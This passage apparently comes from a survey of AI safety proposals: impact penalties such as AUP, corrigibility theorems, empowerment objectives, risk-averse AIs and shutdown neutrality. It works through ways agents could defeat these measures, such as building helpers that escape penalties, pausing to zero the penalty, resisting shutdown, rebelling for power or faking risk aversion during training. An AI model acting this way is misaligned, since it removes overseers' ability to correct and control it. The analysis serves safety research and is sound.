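In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner considered an agent that starts with a solar system's worth of computing hardware. He expected its penalties, and so its impact allowance, to stay roughly the same. But it might make several times as many paperclips by finding more efficient ways to use that allowance. When he discussed agents with a poor understanding of the world, he assumed that designers would not place them near the means to cause great impact.

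The penalty can also be less sensitive when an agent's attainable utility is already high. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, Turner suggested that an agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. He thought going from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power from people. If the formula divides by the no-op value, the penalty is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the first improvement but only 0.09/0.9 = 0.1 for the second, more dangerous one.

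*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports limiting how capable an agent is. It models an agent that maximizes a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the reward people really want. In this model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designers specify the proxy with an astronomical amount of information. If the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, some proxy specified with much less information lets it improve on the present situation. The result applies whether the agent acquired its capabilities gradually or had them from the start. It does not establish where the safe limit lies for a real system.

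Designers could penalize attainable utility above a limit, instead of changes in it. An agent that started above the limit would have a reason to get rid of its abilities, perhaps by destroying equipment or switching itself off. AUP penalizes losses partly to prevent this. A low limit could also rule out the task, since an agent that runs a power station has to be able to control the electricity supply. Withholding passwords and equipment at the start would be simpler, but the agent could then do only the work that does not need them.

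## Attempts to repair the penalty

An agent can evade AUP if it can get better at its own task without getting better at the auxiliary goals. In Turner's example, a paperclip maker does this by building a machine that keeps the paperclip maker's chance of survival constant. Turner responded by removing the separate auxiliary goals.

### Charging for progress at the primary goal

On Turner's account, an agent gains power in order to do better at its own goal, so its ability at that goal is what designers should measure. He built a revised penalty in four steps, starting from the original formula with one auxiliary goal:

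λ × |Q_aux(s, a) − Q_aux(s, ∅)| / Q_aux(s, ∅)

First, Turner replaced the auxiliary goal with the primary goal, R. The survival trick then stops working, because a machine that limits the agent's ability to make paperclips really does hold the agent back. The agent maximizes R_AUP, the task reward minus the penalty. The penalty is never negative, so V for R is at least as high as V for R_AUP in every state. If V for R stays constant, it therefore limits how far the agent's prospects for R_AUP can rise. But this limit may be very high, because V counts everything the agent could achieve if it tried, and Turner thinks that even confining a superintelligent agent to a box would barely reduce it.

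Second, Turner left out immediate reward. Q includes the reward an action earns at once, so penalizing changes in Q penalizes the agent for every paperclip it makes. He wanted to penalize only changes in what the agent could achieve afterwards. The penalty now depends on V_next(a) − V_next(∅), where V_next(a) is the expected V at the next state if the agent takes action a. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the new penalty puts no limit on what the agent grabs in a single step, so it is safe only if grabbing as much reward as possible in one step is harmless.

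Third, Turner changed the penalty's scale. Dividing by the no-op value makes the penalty smaller as the agent grows more powerful, so he divided instead by V(s) − Q(s, ∅), the value the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. If this difference is 0, doing nothing is already the best choice, and the agent does nothing.

Fourth, he dropped the charge for losses. A cautious agent often passes up chances to do better at its task, and it should not have to pay for that. The result is

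penalty = λ × max(V_next(a) − V_next(∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

where every V and Q refers to the primary goal. Designers no longer have to choose auxiliary goals. Turner thought that they would not have to choose the no-op carefully either, and that a random action would do as well, provided it did not systematically help the agent with R.

### What the revised penalty can and cannot tell apart

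The formula works well for an agent that can earn reward immediately. Suppose a factory agent can earn a reward of 1 a day by running its machines. It can also spend ten days expanding, earning nothing, and then earn 10 a day forever. With γ at 0.99, expanding is worth 904 and running the machines is worth 100, so without a penalty the agent expands.

Running the machines incurs no penalty, because it leaves the agent with the same prospects the next day as doing nothing. A day of expansion raises V_next from 904.4 to 913.5. Dividing that increase by the cost of inaction, 9.04, gives a penalty of about 1.01λ. Over ten days, the discounted penalty totals 9.66λ. If λ is above 83, the agent keeps running its existing machines and doesn't expand the factory, which is what Turner wanted.

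Suppose instead that the expansion would bring in 1,000 a day. The gain in V_next and the loss from inaction both grow a hundredfold, so the penalty is still 1.01λ a day. Designers would need a weight above 9,300 to stop the agent. Turner notes that the penalty for one step is generally no more than λ. The penalty therefore measures how closely the agent is following its best plan, and hardly depends on how much power that plan would bring.

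Harmless tasks that take several steps run into the same charge. When the button in the corridor works, the robot's first step towards it raises V_next from 0.729 to 0.81, and the cost of inaction is 0.073. The robot pays 1.11λ for that step and as much again for the next one, although it is only walking to a button. (The figure is 1/γ in both examples, which is why it is slightly larger here.)

Turner tried the revised penalty in the gridworld with the off-switch. The agent without a model now disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less under the original penalty. The revision removed the penalty for finishing the level but penalized the agent for following the best route there. A penalty of about λ on each of eight steps would produce this threshold, since 1 − 8λ reaches 0 at λ = 0.125.

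A much smaller weight was therefore enough to make the agent accept shutdown. But the agent had no harmless way to finish that level, so the test could not show whether it could still do useful work at that weight. If the penalty is about λ for each step along the agent's best route, it would also refuse an eight-step task in a world with no off-switch. Turner said it was an open question whether the formula produces mild behaviour in richer environments.

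Krakovna doubted that the repair would work. She expected the penalty to conflict directly with the task, so that the agent would either pursue R at full strength or do nothing, depending on the penalty's weight λ. She suggested a test in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while also taking over the world, or do nothing. The repair would pass if the agent chose the strawberry alone at some value of λ, and fail if the agent switched directly from world takeover to inaction as λ rose.

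Turner defended the idea behind the formula with the example of a factory manager. The owner tells the manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but threatens to fire him if he adds production capacity or upgrades the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and deal with problems. Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that the order makes sense only because it names what the manager must not do. Shah asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make the workers stay longer, or find a better source of steel, and what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner said these were good questions and postponed answering them.

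The revised penalty also removes protection that the original provided. Krakovna imagined an AI that earns reward for each new virus it designs in a laboratory. The revised formula would penalize it for reading biology textbooks, but not for carelessly letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, because the escape would not increase its ability to design viruses. Turner agreed that the formula would do badly in SafeLife and similar tests, but he had designed it to stop superintelligent agents from taking power. Krakovna was not convinced that such agents would do most of their damage by taking power, since a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war could destroy most of what people value without anyone taking over the world.

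### A helper that makes pausing free

Turner argued that his change at least defeated the helpers Armstrong had described. A helper that keeps the agent's attainable utility for R constant also prevents the agent from doing better at R, so the agent has no reason to build it. Then a reader named Ofer noticed a flaw in how the formula treats inaction, and Armstrong used it to devise a new plan for a helper.

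As with the stepwise baseline in general, the agent only has to avoid penalties while it builds. Suppose building takes five turns and the helper then needs nine turns to finish the task. The agent writes the program first. If the helper is ready on time, it has to hold the agent back for one turn before starting work, but if it is ready one turn late, it starts at once.

| What the agent does | Helper ready after | Turns wasted by the program | Task finished after |
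|---|---|---|---|
| Builds without a break | 5 turns | 1 | 15 turns |
| Pauses once while building | 6 turns | 0 | 15 turns |

At γ = 0.9, both plans are worth 0.9¹⁵ = 0.206. At each building step, V_next is the same whether the agent continues or pauses, so the penalty is 0. The agent wastes one turn and gets a helper that pursues R without restriction. Turner's earlier argument doesn't apply, because the program keeps the two values equal only during construction and then lets the helper do as well as it can.

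Armstrong assumed that building the helper is close to the agent's best plan, but not necessarily the best. If no other plan were better, the agent would lose nothing by pausing, and Turner's rule would have it do nothing for that turn. A designer could hardly rely on this, because the agent would lose something by pausing if any alternative were even slightly better.

Turner answered that the flaw lay in how the formula measures inaction, which he saw as one more design choice to correct. Several times, people had told him that some problem doomed AUP, and he had then found a way around it. He appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that an unbroken run will continue. After five solved problems, for example, the rule gives a 6/7 chance that the next one is solvable. He granted that this problem had survived all his other improvements, which he considered some,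 but not strong, evidence that it was harder.

The rule treats each problem as a separate draw, but the survival machine, the steering lock and the helper with the delay all exploit the flaw Armstrong had identified, which is that the agent can restrict its own future actions. Turner said he basically agreed with this diagnosis. One of the main remaining problems he listed was the agent's incentive to commit itself to permanent inaction as soon as possible. In a later exchange with Krakovna, he accepted that his formulas did not work as well as he would like. He mentioned going back to random auxiliary goals or changing the baseline, but he was not sure either would help.

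### Counting a helper's abilities as the agent's own

If the penalty had used V for the agent and the helper together, it would have penalized Armstrong's agent for its helper's walk past the red button as if the agent had taken that route itself. Designers can make this repair when they know in advance everything that could act for the agent. In a warehouse with twenty registered robots, for example, they could calculate what the agent would achieve if it directed all twenty, whatever programs the robots were running.

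Elsewhere, the penalty needs a general definition of a helper and of what a helper could do. Armstrong's boulder example shows why this is hard. The boulder's momentum determines its path past the red button, just as a robot's program determines that it goes straight ahead, and both follow from the laws of physics. Designers can say that the robot "could" have gone south only by imagining it with a different program, and they then need a reason not to imagine the boulder with a different momentum.

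If designers assume each helper will run its actual program, the combined V counts only what the helper will in fact do, and the agent again incurs no penalty. If they allow for any program at all, every computer the agent sends a message to becomes a possible helper with enormous abilities, and the agent incurs a large penalty for ordering spare parts. A sensible measure would have to fall between these extremes, and would depend on how easily someone could redirect each thing the agent has set in motion.

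People make the boundary harder to draw. A reader of Armstrong's post compared the problem to asking who is responsible when Carl, the son of Alice and Bob, breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age and many other things, and societies have developed complicated rules for such cases. The same reader considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing and penalizing the agent for high attainable utility regardless of who caused it. The agent would then have a reason to stop the people around it from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. Turner thought responsibility was the wrong concept to use and that a simple measure could still work.

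The definition also has to specify what counts as the agent. An agent that is part of the physical world has no special connection to its future self, which is another part of the environment that its present actions shape. Keeping its goals the same until tomorrow is much the same problem as building a successor that shares them. Suppose an agent writes an improved version of its program, starts it on a second computer and deletes the original. These events lead to opposite penalties depending on how they are described. If they are an upgrade, the new abilities belong to the agent and count in V. If the agent has created a helper and then been destroyed, its own V falls to 0 and the helper's abilities don't count.

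Even with a perfect definition, the penalty would be hard to measure, because an agent will often want a helper that is more capable than itself. To calculate what such a helper could achieve, the agent would have to foresee strategies that it is not clever enough to find. People delegate without this foresight, much as a traveller planning a route through a new city trusts herself to work out the individual steps later. But that kind of trust isn't enough to calculate the penalty, which requires a number for the helper's abilities.

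### Clauses against helpers that nobody can stop

Designers might require only that someone can stop a helper, rather than measure what the helper could do. Holtman (2020) explored this in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, using a simulated car factory. An agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button that means "stop making petrol cars", after which it loses 2 points for each one. An electric car always earns 1 point. The agent can also build a second petrol-car assembly line run by a helper. One kind of helper obeys a stop signal from the main agent and the other ignores it, but both cost the same to build.

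Holtman designed an agent to be indifferent to when the button was pressed, but it was also indifferent between building a helper that obeys the stop signal and building one that can't be stopped. He then added a clause that subtracts 10,000 from the reward in any state where an agent with the post-button goals could no longer reach a minimum score. A helper that can't be stopped keeps making ten petrol cars per step, which lowers the score by 20, while the main agent's electric cars raise it by only 10. This makes the minimum score unreachable, so the agent built the helper that obeys the stop signal.

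The clause works without mentioning helpers, because an unstoppable line of petrol cars worsens a score the designers already keep. Holtman points out that it does nothing about a line that makes only petrol engines, because the score counts only finished cars. The agent then has no reason to give the engine line a stop function, and the line can go on making engines after people have decided against petrol cars.

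A direct clause would subtract reward whenever the world contains a helper that the agent created and that nobody can stop. Designers would have to define "created by the agent" and "stopped" without leaving loopholes. Holtman gives the example of an agent that founds and subsidizes a club where people build petrol engines for fun, and the engines go into the agent's cars. When people press the button, the agent can end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members from starting a new one with their own money. Holtman suggests borrowing the idea of property, so that "stop" would mean reducing motion and energy use to a minimum in the parts of the world that the agent owns. This would protect the club, but it would also give the agent a reason to set up helpers that it doesn't own.

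Holtman also suggests that if society made sure that components with a built-in stop function were always the cheapest, an agent that bought parts on the open market would tend to build helpers that people can stop. He expects advanced agents to keep control over their helpers anyway, because an agent that isn't sure what it will need later does better with a helper it can redirect. His proof that the agent is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, relies on this expectation to cover helpers.

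That expectation is reasonable for an agent with no penalty on its own options, but under AUP the opposite can happen. Armstrong's agent had to give up control of its helper because an obedient helper would have raised V. Adding AUP to Holtman's design could therefore remove the incentive that his proof depends on, unless a clause against unstoppable helpers outweighed the penalty the agent avoided by giving up control.

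### Making every successor inherit the same rules

Designers can also leave the penalty as it is and impose a separate requirement on whatever the agent creates. This requirement is needed because a restriction on an agent does not automatically apply to the agents it builds. For example, an agent that limits itself to moderately good options, as a quantilizer does, has no particular reason to build another agent with the same limit.

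*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* starts from five conditions that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when people ask, doesn't prevent them from asking, doesn't try to cause its own shutdown, builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its job. To meet these conditions, the agent pursues five objectives in a fixed order of importance.

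| Rank | Objective | How the agent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the off-switch | Minus any change in the probability that the switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary measures |
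| 5 | The task | The ordinary reward, between −B and B |

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five scores, and the weights are far enough apart that a lower-priority objective cannot outweigh a higher one. If B is 1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the conditions. An agent that acts without approval instead of waiting loses 2 × 10 = 20. The most it could gain on truthfulness, impact and the task together is 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, so it always does better to wait. The smallest impact penalty lowers the sum by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the task reward can add back at most 2.

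The fourth objective extends AUP to an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world and must work with probabilities. For each auxiliary measure, the agent compares the value it expects after its action with the value it would expect if it did nothing for one step. If the chance that people can reach the off-switch would be 0.9 without the action and 0.6 with it, the change is 0.3. If the only other measure stays the same, the average change is 0.15.

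These measures differ from the attainable utilities in the original AUP. One is whether somebody could switch the agent off within a set number of steps while the agent does nothing, so it measures other people's power over the agent. Another is whether the agent's five objectives and their weights are still the same. Both protect people's ability to correct the agent more directly than random goals do, but neither would detect that the agent, or a helper, had acquired a factory.

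*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* changed its baseline between versions. The July 2025 text assumed that doing nothing left the world exactly as it was, so the agent would have been penalized for changes that other people made during the step. The version for a January 2026 workshop assumes that the world carries on while the agent does nothing. This is the stepwise baseline again, with its known weakness that the agent isn't penalized for what a helper does later.

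### What the theorem assumes about helpers

The paper first proves that the best policy is corrigible when the agent makes a single decision. A second theorem covers agents that make many decisions and can create other agents. In each round, the agent can switch itself off, act, or propose an action and wait for approval. One action, "spawn", starts a new agent with a given program, and the state of the world includes a list of all agents created this way.

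The theorem limits the probability that the first agent itself ever acts without approval, lies or takes a step that the impact measure penalizes. The helpers behave safely because *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* defines the spawn action so that every new agent receives the same five objectives, which rules out a helper that ignores shutdown commands. The theorem does not show that an agent free to choose its helper's goals would choose safe ones.

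On a computing platform, designers could make something like this true. If an AI can start new processes only through a function the designers control, that function can attach the five objectives to each process. Every helper then waits for approval, and so does every helper it creates. An AI that divides a software project among copies of itself might work under such a rule.

The rule covers only actions that go through the function. An agent can set a boulder rolling, persuade a person or install a steering lock on itself without spawning anything. The paper's list of actions includes writing, and an agent that can write might write a program that somebody later runs on another machine. To prevent this, designers would have to recognize every action that amounts to creating a helper, which brings back the problem of definition.

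Human approval is then the main protection. Since deference ranks first, the agent must propose a suspicious action before taking it and answer truthfully about it. An overseer who understands the proposal can refuse it, but the paper proves that a fully corrigible agent can still do harm if the overseer approves everything. In its example, the action is worth −2 to people and shutting down is worth −1, but the overseer always approves the action. To guarantee that people benefit on balance, the paper assumes that they switch the agent off whenever they can expect the action to do more harm than shutdown.

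The theorem for many rounds also requires the agent to care very little about the future. Behaving safely in this round has to be worth more than anything the agent could gain in later rounds by misbehaving now. Formally, each safety margin, the least that the agent loses by breaking a particular rule, must exceed

2 × B_max × γ/(1 − γ)

where B_max is the sum of the four safety weights plus B times the task weight. With the weights in the example, B_max is 29 and the margins are 1 for deference, 5 for truthfulness and 0.5 for impact. At γ = 0.9, each of them would have to exceed 522. Larger weights don't help, because they raise B_max as well, and no margin can be more than twice B_max.

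According to the appendix of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a suitable choice of weights can meet the condition only if γ is below 1/3, and sometimes only if it is lower still. Even 1/3 seems too high. The ranking makes B_max more than four times the weight on impact, while the margin for impact is at most that weight, so γ would have to be below 1/9. At γ = 1/3, a reward five steps away counts for only 1/243 of its value, so an agent would seldom find it worthwhile to build a helper or gather resources. For higher discount factors, the appendix proposes capping the rewards. Capping the task reward alone would not be enough, since most of B_max comes from the safety objectives.

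Small errors also add up quickly. The theorem allows for an agent that has learned its objectives imperfectly, but its limit on the probability of failure contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At γ = 1/3, this factor is 29,524 after ten rounds, so the learning errors must be tiny for the limit to fall below 100% and be informative. A further result covers gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the agent breaks none of the rules, this result guarantees only that the chance of losing more than half of control within ten rounds is at most 98.8%.

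These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might do much better. The paper reports no experiment that tests the complete framework. The July 2025 version suggested ways to estimate each objective in a language model, such as using factual questions to measure truthfulness. The 2026 version omits these suggestions and says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

Finally, an attacker might overwrite the objectives of an agent or one of its helpers. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it is still safe after such a change. One could build an agent that misbehaves exactly when some other program finishes running, so a perfect safety checker could also determine whether any program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. The paper recommends checking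 a fixed number of steps, which is feasible. But a helper could pass this check by waiting until it is over, much as Armstrong's helper waited two turns before acting without restraint.

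## Alternatives to penalizing the agent's own options

The repairs so far all penalize or restrict what the agent can do or create. Other proposals leave the agent's own options out of the calculation. Designers could reward an AI for what people can do, make it content with modest but reliable gains, or make it neutral about when people switch it off. For each proposal, we need to know whether the AI still has a reason to gain power and whether it could use a helper to escape the restriction.

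### People's power as the objective

AUP measures only the agent's own options, so it misses an agent that comes to dominate people by weakening them. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose measuring people's power directly. Their objective rates each person's power by how well that person could achieve a wide variety of goals, allowing for imperfect planning. It then combines the ratings across people and over time, penalizing inequality and risk. The AI maximizes the result "softly", choosing better options more often without always choosing the best.

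An objective can penalize inequality. For example, a much cruder rule than theirs would add up the square root of each person's power. If one person has 9 units of power and another has none, the score is 3. If each has 4, the score is 4, even though they have only 8 units between them.

An AI with such an objective still has a reason to gain power. To give a village more options, it might build a bridge, and for that it needs steel, money and machines. But taking these from people lowers its score unless others gain more than those people lose. The AI might also interfere with ordinary life, because people give up options whenever they spend their savings or choose one career over another. An agent rewarded for keeping its own empowerment high had a similar reason to stop people from using things up.

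### Helping one person at another's expense

An objective of this kind protects only the people it includes. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to everyone else. Its gridworlds contain a user, a bystander and an assistant that learns to help only the user. On a grid of 25 squares with walls and boxes, the user and the bystander each walk to a goal square, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Boxes block them both, but the assistant can move boxes.

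The experimenters measured a person's empowerment as how much their actions influence where they end up three steps later. If the assistant has blocked every way out for a bystander, her empowerment is 0. They called her disempowered if her empowerment over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four types of assistant, and trained the assistants with two rewards. One reward was the user's empowerment, and the other was for helping the user reach the goal the assistant inferred. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

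| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because her movements got in the user's way. The other assistant had less reason to freeze her, because its calculation of the user's empowerment assumed the bystander would move at random. So the low figure of 27% comes from this modelling assumption and does not show that the assistant took the bystander's interests into account.

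Some assistants harmed the bystander just by standing in the way. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stayed on the goal square. AUP would hardly penalize this, since an assistant gains few options by standing on a square. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it in place because the user never needed to go there. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. Some of the percentages may therefore include failures to help as well as harm. The program that generated the layouts searched for starting squares where boxes could trap the user, so the rates do not measure how common such conflicts are elsewhere.

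The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for empowering both the user and the bystander. Yang and colleagues tried this in a separate set of 110 layouts. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward. The researchers weighted both people equally, but they point out that nobody has a correct set of weights and that an assistant would need to know what actions are available to every bystander.

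These assistants could not build anything, so we can only reason about what a helper would do. A measure of people's power tracks their options rather than the AI's, so if a helper locks a door, the people behind it lose the same options as if the AI had locked it. The AI's score falls too, as long as the AI can foresee the loss. Armstrong's helper kept V steady by promising to step aside if the agent ever pursued an auxiliary goal. The agent never did, so the helper never had to keep its promise. A helper that made the same promise to people would have to keep it, because people do pursue their goals. The AI could still use a helper to take power in ways the objective misses, such as by disempowering people it doesn't count or causing losses after the period it covers. If designers turned the measure into a penalty with a stepwise baseline, the helper could also do its damage after the AI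 had stopped acting.

### Empowering designated people

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, settle which people an AI should empower by designating them as its "principals". They would give the AI one overriding goal, to empower its principals to understand, guide, correct and switch it off. The AI would protect itself only as a tool that its principals want to keep, and would obey a shutdown command immediately. It would acquire resources only when they directed it to.

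In one of their examples, an AI notices that it is using more resources than it needs. It cuts its consumption to 80% of the current level, which it expects to cause no significant loss. It could go as low as 45%, but would be slow and less intelligent, so it asks the principal what to do. AUP would give an agent no such reason to ask, and might penalize it for giving up the resources.

This goal removes the AI's reason to gain power for itself, but the principal may still want power. If the principal wants to dominate a market, the AI has a reason to gather whatever that requires, which puts other people in the position of the bystander. Potham and Harms call for vetting principals, auditing their instructions and building in technical limits on some harmful actions. Those limits would have to override the single goal or operate outside it.

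The goal also reverses the incentive that led Armstrong's agent to give up control of its helper. An AI that wants its principal to stay in control would work against its own goal by building a helper that ignores the principal. This is an inference from the goal, and it assumes the AI has learned the goal correctly. An AI that had learned to please its principal, without caring whether the principal could correct it, might build a helper that nobody could redirect.

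Potham and Harms suggest that the goal may reinforce itself, since an AI that wants to be correctable has a reason to become more so. They plan tests on language models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), but report no results. They leave to later research how to ensure that the goal survives when an AI modifies itself.

### Making AI systems averse to risk

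*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes letting an AI want resources but training it to value each extra dollar or hour of computing less than the one before. Developers would also pay the AI for its work and, after some vetting, let it spend the money on whatever it wants. An AI with unintended goals would then have something to lose by rebelling.

Suppose an agent can have $40 for certain, or an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average amount, takes it. Forethought wants AI systems that take the $40. It recommends a concave utility function, one whose graph rises less and less steeply:

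u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

w is the agent's wealth in dollars, and α (alpha) sets how risk-averse the agent is. If α is 0.01 and the agent starts with no wealth, the two options compare as follows.

| Option | Average amount | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for certain | $40 | 0.330 |
| Even chance of $100 or nothing | $50 | 0.5 × 0.632 = 0.316 |

The agent takes the $40, and with this function it would do so no matter how rich it already was. Its utility can never exceed 1, and $394 is enough to give it a utility of 0.98.

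This makes rebellion unattractive compared with a small payment. In Forethought's example, an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. Rebelling is worth at most 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and cooperating for $394 is worth 0.51 × 0.9806 = 0.5001, so the AI cooperates. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would demand more than half the universe. Forethought recommends paying far more than the minimum, partly in case people have misjudged the AI.

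Paying the AI raises S, the value of its best permitted plan, in the inequality p − c > S, which is based on Carlsmith's conditions. It does so cheaply if the AI is risk-averse. But if the AI gets nothing when people break their promise, S can't exceed the chance that they keep it. An AI that is 99% sure of a successful takeover and 95% sure of payment would rebel whatever the sum, unless something else deterred it. Forethought accepts this limit and hopes to make deals with earlier, less powerful systems, which could reveal their true goals or help with safety research.

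Risk aversion therefore removes the reason to gamble on gaining enormous power, but the AI still has a reason to gain power. Forethought agrees that its AI would still prefer more resources to fewer, and thinks it might be extremely difficult to train that preference away. Too much risk aversion also encourages small thefts. Suppose an AI can work for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At α = 0.01 it works, but at α = 0.1 it steals, because $10 is already worth 0.63 to it.

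### Whether risk aversion would last

Forethought argues that a clever AI would have no particular reason to abandon its preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe as foolish. A common argument against risk aversion is that gambles average out when an agent faces many of them. But an agent with the recommended function that rejects a single gamble also rejects any number of independent copies of it. For example, ten of the gambles above are worth $500 on average, against $400 for ten safe choices, and the chance of ending up with very little is small. Under the recommended function, though, the ten gambles have an average utility of 0.978 and the ten safe choices 0.982. Real systems could only approximate the function, and Forethought concedes that the approximation might leave them open to such arguments.

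Its greater doubts are about training. Developers can offer an AI gambles over hundreds or thousands of dollars, but they cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Risk aversion learned at low stakes may not carry over to stakes that high. An AI that already has ambitious goals and understands its situation could also pretend to be risk-averse until training ends. Forethought thinks this is less likely if the training starts early, since an AI may learn a simple attitude to risk more quickly than a complicated goal.

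Experiments so far support only part of the proposal. Forethought reports that in its initial tests on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes models of 9 to 31 billion parameters that learned risk aversion by being trained to have a described character trait, and showed it in situations unlike those in training. The paper leaves open whether these preferences are coherent enough for people to buy the models' cooperation.

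Current models are already somewhat averse to risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of a gamble's average value for certainty at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 10% and 24%, respectively. Forethought needs far more risk aversion than this. Even at the mildest setting Forethought works through, with α at 0.000001, an agent would give up 86% of the average value of an even chance of $10 million or nothing, and the price of cooperation in the rebellion example is already $3.94 million.

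The effect of helpers again has to be inferred. The utility function depends on what the AI ends up with, not what it could do, so the AI gains nothing by giving up control of a helper. It would also have reason to avoid building a risk-neutral helper, which might gamble away the resources they both depend on. But helpers can make a takeover more likely to succeed. If a single attempt has a 30% chance of success, the AI prefers a 51% chance of sufficient payment. If it can build three helpers that try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³ = 66%, and no payment offered with a 51% chance is enough. In practice, one failed attempt would probably alert people to the others, but an AI that could prevent this would be harder to deter with payment.

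### Neutrality about shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley focuses on one instrumental goal, staying switched on. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A paperclip maker with this property prefers a ten-step trajectory with more paperclips to one with fewer. It has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a twenty-step one, which for Thornley means that it chooses between them at random.

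This differs from valuing the two lives equally, because then one more paperclip in the longer life would make the agent prefer it, whereas under POST even a million more would not. Thornley compares this to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint.

Real agents usually choose between lotteries, which assign probabilities to living for different lengths of time. Thornley proves that an agent with no preference between lotteries over different lengths never accepts a loss merely to make one length more likely than another. The proof also assumes conditions that he expects any competent agent to meet. In his example, a paperclip maker can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of resources on resisting it.

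| Choice | Paperclips if shut down after one step | Paperclips if shut down after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 90%) | 3 (probability 10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 10%) | 2 (probability 90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length of life. It allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more paperclip at both lengths.

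The argument holds only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent less able to achieve its goal. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because the agent could have put the same time and energy into that goal. His exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the off-button because that happens to be the best site. Several separate off-switches would make such an accident unlikely to matter.

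A neutral agent still has other reasons to gain power. It wants resources that help at a given length of life, and it can make long-term investments. It may even take resources more recklessly. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent earns money for its user and can work for $1 or steal $2. If people don't shut it down afterwards, it earns another $100. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown from 1% to 99%, so working earns $100 on average and stealing only $3. The neutral agent steals because stealing earns $1 more at each length of life. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it not to steal.

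This recklessness could interfere with Forethought's proposal. An AI that rebels risks, among other things, being shut down and losing the pay it would otherwise have earned. A neutral agent ignores changes in the chance of shutdown, so developers would have to threaten it with lower pay while it is still running.

The evidence for neutrality in capable systems is theoretical. Thornley reports that he and his co-authors trained simple reinforcement-learning agents by reducing their reward when they repeatedly chose trajectories of the same length. The agents could not remember their earlier choices, so they did best by choosing at random, and the method worked well. The experiment did not test whether an advanced agent would let people switch it off. Thornley also acknowledges that neutral agents violate a standard condition of rational choice, which might give them a reason to modify their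 own preferences. He expects this to be difficult, costly and easy to notice.

### Helpers that outlast a neutral agent

Thornley argues that if a neutral agent copies itself, the copies will also be neutral. He adds that to make a capable helper that resists shutdown, the agent would probably have to set up a training process, which people could watch for.

He also finds a case in which the agent would build a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf. The agent earns $1 in each of its first two steps, and then a coin is tossed. If the agent loses the toss, it survives the third step but earns nothing more. If it wins, people will probably shut it down before the third step, but if they don't, it earns another $3. A robot that resists shutdown only after a win would make $5 lives a larger share of the three-step lives. The average for a three-step life would rise from $2.50 to $3.33, while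 a two-step life would still earn $2. The neutral agent ignores how likely each length is but cares about the average within each length, so it builds the robot if the robot is free.

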